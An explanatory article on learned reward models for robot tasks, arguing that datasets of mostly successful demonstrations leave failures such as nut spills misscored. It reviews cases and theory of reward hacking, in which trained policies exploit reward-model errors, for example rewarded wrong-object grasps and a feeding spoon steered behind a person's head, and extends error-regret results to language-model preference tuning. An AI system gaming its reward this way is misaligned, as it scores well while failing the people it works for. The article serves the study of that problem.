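# Why Learned Reward Models Need Failures in Their Training Data

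## What a learned reward model does and why its data lack failures

A reward model is a function that scores how well an AI system carried out a task. Engineers traditionally wrote a separate function by hand for each task, which might give points for moving the gripper closer to a cup or a bonus for opening a drawer. A learned reward model replaces the handwritten rule with a neural network fitted to examples. It takes a recording of what a robot did and a description of the task, and returns a score. Many recent ones start from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text that can answer questions about pictures or video. One such network can score many tasks, including some that nobody wrote a rule for.

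Robotics needs learned judges because there are few quick, easy ways to check results in the physical world. A computer can run a unit test on code with very little time or effort. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, describes why robots are harder to judge: success must often be inferred from imperfect sensor readings, testing takes time on physical machines, and a single wrong action can ruin the task or damage the hardware.

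### The basic terms

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to pour the nuts from a red cup onto a plate. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) use this task in *Position*, where they argue that reward models for robots need examples of bad behaviour. The arm grips the cup, carries it to the plate and tips it. Most of the nuts land on the plate, but some land on the table.

The policy is the system that selected the arm's movements. Given the current camera images $o$ and the instruction $c$, it produces a probability distribution over the next actions. The trajectory, or rollout, is the full record of the attempt. A demonstration is a trajectory that someone recorded to show how to do the task, usually by steering the arm remotely. Nearly all demonstrations end with the nuts in the right place.

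The reward model maps the trajectory and the instruction to scores, $R_\theta(o_{1:T}; c) \rightarrow r_{1:T}$, where $\theta$ are the network's learned parameters and $T$ is the number of time steps. Some reward models score every step, while others give only one score at the end.

A value model, by contrast, predicts from the current state how well the attempt will turn out, formally the expected sum of future rewards. If the cup begins to tip a few centimetres short of the plate, a good value model's prediction should drop before any nut falls. In *π*0.6*, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a value model to predict the number of steps left until success, rescaled to run from −1 up to 0 at completion. Such a prediction depends on which policy acts next, because a policy that can pick spilled nuts off the table is more likely to succeed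 after a spill than one that cannot.

### What the score can mean

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted 114 methods by the question each one's output answers. Four questions cover the field, and some models answer more than one.

The simplest reward is whether the attempt succeeded. For the nut-pouring task, someone has to decide how many nuts on the table count as a failure. A yes-or-no reward then gives a pour that spilled two nuts too many the same score as an attempt that never left the starting position.

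A progress score measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the task is done. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that such a score is useful because a success signal at the end does not show whether the robot is currently advancing, standing still or undoing earlier work. The extra information seems to help. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict either success or progress in simulated manipulation tasks, then trained policies on the predictions. Policies trained on predicted progress learned nearly as fast as those trained on the simulator's true reward, while policies trained on predicted success did significantly worse.

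Progress labels are also easy to produce if the attempt succeeded. The usual method gives frame $t$ of a $T$-frame demonstration the label $t/T$, so the halfway point of the video counts as half the task. In a failed attempt, this method doesn't give a sensible label to the frame in which the nuts hit the table.

Preference models compare two attempts. The common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that attempt A is better than attempt B depend only on the difference between their scores:

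$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Two attempts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring attempt's chance to about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a preference score by itself has no fixed zero point and no value that marks the task as done. If both attempts spill, the tidier one wins the comparison even though it also failed.

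The remaining kind of output is expected return, which a value model produces to predict how well an attempt will go from its current state. A single model can produce several kinds of output. The reward model Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), for example, outputs progress, success and a preference from one network.

### What people use the score for

A false positive is a failed trajectory that the reward model scores as a success. For example, when Tian and colleagues ran three reward models on a video of nuts being poured, two kept raising the score while nuts were spilling off the plate. How much harm a false positive does depends on how the score is used.

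In reinforcement learning, the policy makes many attempts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\phi$ to make high-scoring behaviour more likely:

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{o_{1:T} \sim \pi_\phi}\big[R_\theta(o_{1:T}; c)\big].$$

The formula uses only the score, not the task itself. If a sloppy pour gets full marks, the algorithm makes sloppy pours more common, and the error grows with training. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues saw this on a real robot arm. Their starting policy succeeded in 20% of trials at a simple task. Training on Robometer's scores raised that to 85%, while training on RoboReward's scores raised it to only 55%, because RoboReward often gave top marks for picking up the wrong object. Those scores ended attempts too early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer has a milder form of the same fault. In *CriticHack* (2026),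 training on its scores produced about 9 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training on the simulator's measure of task completion.

A reward model can also choose among candidate actions while the policy stays fixed. The policy proposes several next movements, a predictive model estimates what each would lead to, and the robot executes the one with the highest score. Only the order of the candidates matters, so a false positive does no harm unless it outranks a better candidate. When it does, the real robot makes a bad movement, but the policy does not learn from it and the next choice starts afresh. Bad choices can still add up, and Liang, Lin and colleagues cite a case in which a scorer poorly matched to its policy cut simulated success to under a fifth on instructions designed to expose weaknesses.

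In filtering, a team scores thousands of stored recordings of mixed quality, keeps the ones that score well and trains a new policy to copy them. A false positive puts a spill among the examples to copy. The damage is limited because the set of recordings is fixed, no policy is learning to exploit further errors in the reward model, and a person can look through what was kept. But when Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared ways of retrieving training clips from unlabelled recordings, small amounts of unsuitable footage were enough to degrade the resulting policies.

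The last use is to stop a failing attempt. A monitor tracks the score during execution and halts the robot or calls a person when the score indicates trouble. A false positive here is a missed alarm, so the robot continues and may cause damage. Timing matters as much as accuracy. An alarm can save the nuts if it comes as the cup starts to tip in the wrong place, but not after they have all rolled off the table.

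Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs to be more accurate the more strongly a policy is selected or trained to score well on it. Picking or filtering whole attempts requires only that the model rank them correctly. Reinforcement learning requires the most accuracy, because it trains the policy towards any behaviour that scores well, whether or not that behaviour does the task.

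### Why the data are mostly successes

The main reason large robot datasets contain few failures is that people collected them chiefly for imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in a recording. A spill is a bad example for that purpose, so leaving it out is good practice. Lee and colleagues argue that data dominated by successes suit imitation but are a poor basis for a reward model, which has to tell partial progress from failure.

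The standard case is *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot, and used data from the pool to train policies by imitation. Builders of reward models later used the same collection because nothing else matched its breadth. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues treated every episode they used from it as a successful demonstration and gave each one the maximum score of 5. Without added negative examples, a model that gave every episode a 5 would have made no errors on that part of the data.

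Open X-Embodiment includes data from scripted programs as well as human demonstrations, so "mostly successful demonstrations" describes it accurately. A comparison table in *DROID* (2024), which introduced another large robot dataset, shows that scripted programs produced all of the earlier dataset RoboNet and 15% of BridgeData V2. The collection absorbed most of the datasets in that table.

DROID also shows that failures can be recorded and still be left out of training. Its 50 data collectors labelled each attempt, marking about 76,000 as successes and roughly 16,000, or about one in six, as failures. The team released the failures but did not count them towards the dataset's size, and later users can easily drop them. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which describes a recent robot policy, built its DROID training set from 74,604 episodes, all marked successful.

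The other major reason is that robot failures are slow, laborious and sometimes dangerous to collect. A language model can produce thousands of bad answers in a few minutes without breaking anything. A robot fails in real time, one attempt at a time, and someone has to reset the scene before the next try, for example by sweeping up spilled nuts and refilling the cup. Some failures can destroy the equipment or hurt someone, so few laboratories would cause them on purpose. Companies that run machines at scale do accumulate failure data, but they seldom publish them. Tian and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where most safety-critical failure data remain proprietary.

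Failed attempts are also hard to label. Since $t/T$ makes no sense for one, a person would have to judge its progress moment by moment, which is slow. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues observe that reward models built on progress labels therefore left large amounts of recorded suboptimal data unused.

### How a policy leaves the demonstrations behind

The lack of failures matters because reward models also have to score trajectories that aren't demonstrations. A trajectory is out of distribution when it is unlike the model's training data, so low training error is little evidence that the model will score it accurately. Coverage is the extent to which the training data include the kinds of trajectory the model will have to score. A dataset of ten thousand clean pours may cover kitchens, cups and lighting very well but include no examples of nuts spilled on the table.

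Policies reach such places even when they copy demonstrations well. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic argument. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visited, the number of mistakes over $T$ steps grows like $T^2\epsilon$ in the worst case, rather than $T\epsilon$. This is because one mistake can take the policy somewhere the expert never went, where it has no example to follow and may keep making mistakes until the end. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, $T^2\epsilon$ is 10 and $T\epsilon$ is 0.1. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this covariate shift, where small deviations lead to unfamiliar states, which cause larger deviations. The argument is about policies, but a reward model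 trained on the same demonstrations has to score the states where the policy ends up.

Reinforcement learning then moves the policy further, and does so deliberately. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed the effect in language models. Write $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta)$ for the average error of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on outputs of policy $\pi$. Training on outputs of the starting policy $\pi^1$ yields, with unlimited data, the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that are best for $\pi^1$. After some updates the policy has become $\pi^i$, for which other parameters $\theta^*$ would be best, and so

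$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \geq \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*).$$

The two sides are typically equal only at the first training step. More data from the starting policy does not eliminate the difference, at least when the network cannot represent human preferences exactly. In practice, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people perceive stalls or falls.

A robot's reward model starts with worse training data than the reward models in that analysis, which learned from the language models' own outputs, both better and worse ones. The robot's demonstrations come from a skilled person, so they differ from the robot's own behaviour from its first attempt. The remedy that Ackermann and colleagues propose does not work for the robot. They give more weight to old examples that the new policy would be likely to produce, which works because a language model assigns every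 possible answer at least some probability. If the robot's dataset contains no spills, there are no spill examples to reweight, and the successes alone do not determine what score a spill should get.

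## Why successes alone do not fix the score of a failure

Successful pours do not determine the score of a spill, because many functions fit those pours equally well but give the spill different scores. The argument differs for each kind of reward model, and a fix that works for one may not help another.

### A success classifier can answer "success" every time

A success classifier outputs the probability $p_i$ that trajectory $i$ fulfils its instruction. The usual training loss is cross-entropy. For $N$ trajectories with labels $y_i$, where 1 means success and 0 means failure, it is

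$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

If every label is 1, the terms with $(1-y_i)$ vanish and the loss reduces to $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_i$. Its minimum is zero, reached when $p_i = 1$ for every trajectory. A model that scores every pouring attempt correctly reaches this minimum, but so does a function that returns 1 for any input, including a blank screen.

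A network can easily reach the constant answer. The last layer of a classifier normally adds a number $b$, called the bias, before converting the result to a probability. A network that ignores the video and sets $b = 5$ gives everything a 99.3% chance of success, and its loss is about 0.007. At $b = 10$ the loss is about 0.00005. Because every training example is a success, training only pushes $b$ upwards.

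A real network may still learn something about pouring during training, so its output for a spill depends on how it handles unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found on eight image and text datasets that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards the output that would minimise training loss if the network had to give the same one for every input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the biases determined the output. For an ordinary classifier with many classes, that output is a cautious spread of probability over the classes, but for a classifier trained only on positive labels it is "success".

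That last step is an inference, because Kang and colleagues did not test classifiers trained on only one label. They also found exceptions to the pattern, such as inputs designed to fool the network. A spill may not count as unfamiliar either, because most of its frames look like a good pour, which the classifier has already learned to score near 1.

### A progress model can act as a clock

Progress models usually learn from $t/T$ labels. The reward model of Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, for example, minimises a squared error on each demonstration:

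$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R_\theta(o_{1:t}; c) - \frac{t}{T}\Big)^2 .$$

The function $R = t/T$ brings this sum to zero on every demonstration, but it depends only on how far through the video a frame comes, not on what the frame shows. That position is simple to determine if every video has the same number of frames.

Suppose such a clock scores an eight-frame video in which the robot tips the cup too early and all the nuts land on the table. The right-hand column gives scores a sensible person might assign.

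| Frame | What happens | Clock | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm reaches for the cup | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | The gripper closes on the cup | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | The arm lifts the cup | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | The cup moves towards the plate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | The cup tips early and some nuts hit the table | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| 6 | Half the nuts are on the table | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 7 | The cup is empty and so is the plate | 0.875 | 0 |
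| 8 | The arm puts the cup down | 1 | 0 |

The clock's scores add up to 4.5, exactly what a perfect eight-frame pour would earn. The person's add up to 1.85.

Some training methods use the change in score over the next $H$ frames, to find out which actions helped. The clock fails here too. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, point out that the change in a $t/T$ label is always

$$\frac{t+H}{T} - \frac{t}{T} = \frac{H}{T},$$

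the same for every frame of the episode. Tipping the cup early earns as much credit as gripping it did.

If demonstrations vary in length and the model sees only the frames so far, a clock no longer fits perfectly. Suppose half the demonstrations last 6 frames and half last 10. Frame 3 then has the label 0.5 in some videos and 0.3 in others, and a clock's best prediction is 0.4. The network can now reduce its error by using the content of the images, but it may rely on the wrong features. Zhao and colleagues warn that a model may explain the differences between labels by appearance, texture or the speed of the demonstrator.

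The time label is also wrong within some successful demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues studied robots flattening and folding cloth, where a slipping grip can put wrinkles back into a smoothed garment. They re-estimated each frame's progress by averaging the time labels of similar-looking frames from other episodes. By this estimate, 13.4% of frames in 150 episodes came just before a loss of progress, although the time label rose throughout. A state with no close match in other episodes keeps its original label, so this correction does not help with a kind of spill that no demonstration contains.

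A vision-language model can behave like a clock without any training on $t/T$. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed such models the frames of a video in order and asked what percentage of the task was complete at each frame. The answers tended to rise steadily whatever the quality of the attempt. Ma and colleagues suggest that training on ordered video teaches the models to use frame order as a cue.

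Their paper also introduced a popular test, value-order correlation, which measures how well a model's scores for an expert video agree with the order of its frames. As Liang, Lin and colleagues observe, any score that rises with time passes, so the clock gets a perfect 1. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can do well on this test and still miss mistakes. They marked the moments in real robot demonstrations when the operator began to correct a mistake, then checked whether reward models scored the robot higher before the mistake than at that moment. Robometer reached 0.994 on value-order correlation but scored the earlier state higher in only 8.6% of comparisons. A value model trained on the number of steps to success reached 0.985 on the correlation and 29.6% on the comparisons. Both models were good at telling whole failed attempts from successful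 ones, so they measured more than elapsed time, but they were poor at noticing a mistake inside an attempt that went on to succeed.

### A value model learns how long success takes

Value models are commonly trained with a reward of −1 for every step until the task is done and 0 at the end, so a demonstration that finishes at step $T$ has the value $-(T-t)$ at step $t$. The model learns the average of these values, which *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) writes as minus the expected "steps-to-go".

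This looks like a measure of how well things are going, but a crucial quantity is missing. Let $p(s)$ be the chance of success from state $s$, let $d(s)$ be the average number of steps left when the attempt succeeds, and let failure cost $C$. Ignoring the steps a failed attempt takes before it ends, the value should be

$$V(s) = -\,p(s)\,d(s) - \big(1-p(s)\big)\,C .$$

Every state in a dataset of successes led to success, so the data look as if $p(s) = 1$ everywhere, and the model learns only $-d(s)$.

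Fitting a model only to successes can reverse the order of two options. Suppose a fast pour takes 10 steps and works half the time, while a careful pour takes 20 steps and always works. A model fitted to the successes gives the fast pour −10 and the careful one −20, so it ranks the fast pour higher. If a failure scores −1,000, the correct values are −505 and −20. Amin and colleagues include such a penalty in the value model for π*0.6, using a constant large enough to give failed episodes low values. The constant has no effect unless the data contain failed episodes.

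The expert's policy is also not uniquely defined in states that no demonstration visits, as Luo, Xu and Ma (2019) explain in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*. Any behaviour in those states is consistent with the demonstrations, and each choice implies different values. In their small grid world example, a value function learned from a few paths to the goal extrapolates falsely to squares off those paths. Luo and colleagues propose making values fall with distance from the demonstrations, but this is an extra assumption that the successes do not imply.

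Time-to-success models can still catch some mistakes. In *To Err is Robotic*, Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) trained one on expert demonstrations and compared its predictions with the time that had actually passed. If the model predicts 20 more steps, then five steps later it should predict about 15. If it still predicts 20, the robot has made no progress, so the system backs off and tries something else. This raised average success rates by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 50 on real robots. They also found that unfamiliar mistakes were easy to detect because they caused sharp jumps in the predictions.

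The check works well for a missed grasp, because the robot visibly gets no closer to finishing, but it works less well when the mistake looks like progress. If the predicted time to finish keeps falling while the cup spills onto the table, the predictions are consistent with each other and the check misses the mistake.

### Inverse reinforcement learning cannot rule out a constant reward

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour. It assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally and looks for a reward function under which that is true. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average under reward function $R$. Then $R$ explains the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ if

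$$J_R(\pi_E) \geq J_R(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi .$$

Now let $R$ equal the same number $k$ at every step, whatever the robot does. Over $T$ steps, a careful pour, a spill, and standing still all collect $kT$. The two sides are always equal, so a constant reward satisfies the condition for any demonstration. If attempts can end at different times, the totals may differ, but a reward of zero everywhere still satisfies it.

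More than one reward can explain the same behaviour, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that researchers have known this since they first formulated the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. More demonstrations give a more precise picture of what the demonstrator does, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

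One solution is to compare the expert with something worse. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) picks the reward function that creates the largest gap between the expert and a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. A constant reward creates no gap, so the method does not choose it. In the paper's experiments, a small number of poor trajectories was enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a similar comparison and also proposes a penalty on rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal. The penalty needs no bad trajectories, but it would count against a good technique that nobody demonstrated.

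Cao and colleagues showed that one can also recover the reward, up to an added constant, by observing the same demonstrator in sufficiently different environments. Their result requires a demonstrator who favours better actions but never rules out worse ones, so that how often each inferior action appears indicates how bad it is. Editing the mistakes out of robot demonstrations removes much of that information.

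### Low average error can hide a disastrous policy

So far the data have contained no failures, but adding a few may not be enough, as *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., ICML 2025) proves. The problem, called error-regret mismatch, is that a reward model can have low error on the data while the policy that maximises its score does badly at the real task.

Lukas Fluri sets out the conditions in a summary on the forum LessWrong. Let $D$ be the distribution of training data over pairs of a state $s$ and an action $a$, let $R$ be the true reward and let $\hat R$ be the learned one. The reward model's expected error is at most $\epsilon$ if

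$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)|}{\max R - \min R}\right] \leq \epsilon .$$

Regret measures how much true reward a policy loses:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J_R(\pi')} .$$

Regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. For a chosen error limit $\epsilon$ and regret limit $L$, a data distribution is safe if every reward model with error at most $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

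There is some good news in the theory. If $D$ gives every state-action pair a positive probability, then a small enough $\epsilon$ makes it safe. A sufficient condition is

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range} J_R}{\operatorname{range} R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and "range" means the largest value minus the smallest. The smallest probability in the data appears as a factor, which makes the requirement very strict. Suppose the rarest pair has probability 0.001 and the limit on regret is 0.1. Even in the most favourable case, the average error has to be below about 0.00007. If some pairs never appear, the smallest probability is zero and the condition gives no guarantee at all.

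For a fixed $\epsilon$, the data distribution is unsafe if there is a policy with regret of at least $L$ and all the state-action pairs that policy visits have a total probability below $\epsilon$ in the data.

A reward model can be exactly right everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy visits, and give those pairs the maximum score. Its error there is at most 1, and those pairs make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data, so its expected error is below $\epsilon$. But the bad policy gets the maximum score at every step, so no other policy can score higher.

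Suppose the nut-pouring robot hides the nuts under the plate in one of every thousand attempts in the data, and the reward model scores those attempts 1 instead of 0 but scores everything else perfectly. Its expected error is $0.001 \times 1 = 0.001$, and a test on 2,000 similar attempts would contain about two examples of the mistake. If pouring the nuts properly scores 0.9 on average because some usually fall off, hiding them scores higher. A policy that learns to hide them every time gets an average score of 1 while doing none of the task. On that policy's attempts, the reward model's expected error is 1, a thousand times higher than on the original data.

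Even a simple optimiser can find such a gap. If a system samples 1,000 attempts from the original policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that the sample contains at least one hidden pile of nuts. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of search many times.

Sometimes no data distribution is safe. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies and no two visit the same state-action pair, their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one has a share of $\epsilon$ or less. Fluri argues that this is plausible for chatbots, since a harmful answer can come in many styles and each can be rare. Penalising a policy for straying from its starting point does not always remove the problem. The paper proves similar results for that kind of training, including the standard method for tuning language models on human preferences.

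These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model can fit the data, not that ordinary training will produce one. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case. A physical robot may also be unable to reach some of the states that its reward model would score incorrectly.

Experiments do show this mismatch, however. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes policies that exploit a success classifier by reaching unfamiliar states that it wrongly classifies as successes. According to the paper, a fixed set of negative examples can prevent this only if it covers the entire state space. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot reinforcement learning, includes a method that instead treats every state the policy visits as a negative example and updates the classifier after each round.

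### More successes leave the gap open

Adding successes can lower the measured error without changing the reward model. Suppose 1,000 trajectories include one failure that the model scores as a success. That failure contributes 0.001 to the average error. After someone adds 9,000 more successes, all scored correctly, it contributes only 0.0001, although the model still scores it as a success.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a related effect when they trained reward models on comparisons of a simulated running robot's behaviour. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the policy that generated the examples trained between rounds of data collection. When that policy trained longer, it performed better and its examples clustered in the high-reward region, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished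 reward model did worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model had too few examples of poor and middling behaviour to guide an untrained policy. They did not see the same trend in their small grid environments.

More successes help a reward model recognise a good pour in a new kitchen or with a different cup, so it wrongly rejects fewer successes. A success at one task can also serve as a failure at another. Zhang, Luo and colleagues pair videos with unrelated instructions and train their model to give these pairs zero progress. A model that always answers "success" gets these pairs wrong, and so does one that scores progress by elapsed time. But the pairs only teach the model to tell different tasks apart, such as a pour from a drawer opening, which is much easier than telling a good pour from a spill.

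### When the model credits the wrong cue

A reward model that uses the picture may still rely on something that merely accompanies success, an error called causal confusion. Let $x$ be 1 if the nuts are on the plate and $z$ be 1 if the cup has tipped, and let the reward be $\alpha x + \beta z$. Both $x$ and $z$ are 1 at the end of every good pour, so any weights with $\alpha + \beta = 1$ give every good pour a perfect score of 1.

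A spill has $x = 0$ and $z = 1$, so its score is $\beta$. Any value of $\beta$ from 0 to 1 fits the successes, and adding more successes would not narrow that range. A single spill with the label 0 forces $\beta = 0$.

In a test by Tian and colleagues, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The robot knocked the lid into the bowl, but three reward models still gave the robot high scores as the lid came off and approached the table. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models put too much weight on signs of progress that accompany success in their training data.

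The most systematic study is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Tien, He and colleagues (2022). They trained reward models on three simulated tasks, using 52,326 comparisons for each, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
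|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon towards the back of the head brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. A policy trained on it carried the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. The reward model scored this behaviour higher than that of the policy trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation was not the cause.

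Tien and colleagues made their training data by adding varying amounts of noise to an expert policy, so the data contained many bad trajectories. The reward model for the feeding task correctly ranked spilled food below successful feeding, but its training data had too few examples of the spoon going too far. A failure teaches a reward model to ignore a misleading cue only if that cue is present.

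Removing irrelevant inputs helps when someone can identify them. In the reaching task, the robot's joint angles and speeds did not affect the true reward, and performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed them. People can also give reasons for their choices, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a short one to each comparison. If a person prefers large boxes and the large boxes in the data are usually red, the reward model may later favour a small red box over a large blue one. A stated reason identifies size as the feature that matters. The paper reports much less causal confusion when reasons are included.

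### What architecture, regularisation and pretraining can add

If the data do not determine the score of a failure, some part of the model's design must. Architecture can remove the easiest shortcuts. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that a network with a position marker on every frame could "cheat" by reading progress from the markers, so they marked only the first frame. Some information about order has to remain, because a push and a pull can contain the same frames in reverse order. For the same reason, Ma and colleagues keep the opening frame as a reference point when they shuffle the frames before showing them to a vision-language model.

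A model that can't use elapsed time to estimate progress can rely on another cue. If the arm withdraws at the end of every demonstration, the model can learn to treat withdrawal as a sign that the task is nearly complete, even though an arm also withdraws after a spill. ProcVLM, a model described by Liang, Lin and colleagues, writes out the remaining actions before it estimates progress, which gives it a chance to check the object and the destination. But if it lists the wrong actions, it produces a smooth score for the wrong procedure.

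Regularisation favours some functions over others. In the example with the cup and the plate, a penalty on large weights gives $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, so the spill scores 0.5. That score is better than 1, but it does not depend on how bad a spill is.

Anomaly detection is a closer parallel to learning from successes alone. One family of methods trains a network to map normal examples close to a fixed point and counts anything far from that point as abnormal. The network can meet this training objective by mapping every input to that point, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) treats preventing this collapse as a recurring problem. Removing the bias terms helps, though it may also make the features worse. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) instead trains the network to also predict random labels, which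 it can't do if it maps every input to the same point.

A detector that avoids collapse measures how unusual a trajectory is, which may differ from how bad it is. It may score a successful pour with the left arm as very unusual and a spill of three nuts as almost normal.

Averaging the outputs of several networks can also help, because the outputs tend to differ where the networks have no data. McKinney and colleagues tried this in a small two-room environment where the training data seldom covered the outer room. Single networks sometimes assigned erroneously high rewards there, and many policies trained on them failed. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the one that had generated the data. Averaging works less well if all the networks make the same error. For example, five classifiers trained only on successes may all classify a spill as a success.

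Pretraining is the most promising substitute for failure examples, because it brings in knowledge from outside the robot data. A vision-language model has been trained on pictures and descriptions of spilled food, so it may recognise nuts on a table as a mess without training on any failed robot trajectories. It can also use the instruction to check for the right object, which Liang, Lin and colleagues mention as an alternative to collecting a negative example of every wrong object.

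GPT-5 was one of the models that kept raising the score during Tian and colleagues' nut spill. It had been prompted to reason about the shuffled frames and had no extra training as a robot judge. Tian and colleagues attribute such errors to general scoring habits that models learn in pretraining and no user has calibrated, and to a shortage of similar failures in the pretraining data.

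## How existing reward models score real failures

Two videos, the lid and the nuts, are too few to show how often reward models misjudge real attempts. Tian and colleagues also compared three reward models with human judges on 723 tasks, each with two to six robot attempts.

### Where the human judgments came from

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities tested robot policies on the same type of arm. An evaluator arranged objects in front of the robot, wrote an instruction and ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which. Each attempt ended when the task was done or time ran out. The evaluator scored each attempt from 0 to 100 based on the most progress it reached at any point, said which policy they preferred and explained why in writing. After each pair, the evaluators also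 scored the other five policies on the same task.

Tian and colleagues used these scores to rank the attempts at each task. They ranked the same attempts with each reward model by adding up its scores for the individual frames, $\hat y = \sum_t \hat r_t$. The accuracy of a reward model is then

$$A = \frac{\text{pairs that the model and the human put in the same order}}{\text{pairs with different human scores}},$$

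and guessing gives 0.5.

The first of the three models was ReWiND, the progress model from Zhang, Luo and colleagues, which learns from successful demonstrations and from clips played partly backwards to imitate failures. The second was GVL (Generative Value Learning), the shuffled-frame method from Ma and colleagues, run here on GPT-5. The third was Robo-Dopamine (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate how much closer to the goal one moment is than another. It takes three camera views and a picture of the finished task as input, and its progress labels come from expert trajectories.

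Tian and colleagues tested these models as general-purpose reward models. The original ReWiND recipe includes about five demonstrations per task from the robot's own workplace, but they trained their version on Open X-Embodiment instead. They also ran Robo-Dopamine without the single demonstration its designers use to adapt it to a new task. Both models might do better with those demonstrations.

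### Accuracy falls on harder tasks

The three models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on picking up and placing objects. Their accuracy was in the low to middle 60s for turning objects to a new position and for pouring, and between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard. The other three task types were pushing or pulling, opening or closing, and stacking.

The results for the hardest tasks are based on little data. Of the 723 tasks, 427 were picking and placing, 47 were tool use, and 30 were pouring. Six attempts at a task give 15 pairs, so tool use contributed at most 705 pairs. Even if all of those were independent, chance could move the accuracy by about 4 percentage points either way. The lowest tool-use result is therefore indistinguishable from guessing.

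The drop may also be partly due to the attempts being scored. Atreya and colleagues found that the policies often failed at tool use, sometimes freezing partway. If both attempts fail, the reward model has to distinguish, say, a score of 20 from a score of 30, which is harder than distinguishing a success from a failure. The human scores are probably less reliable in those cases too.

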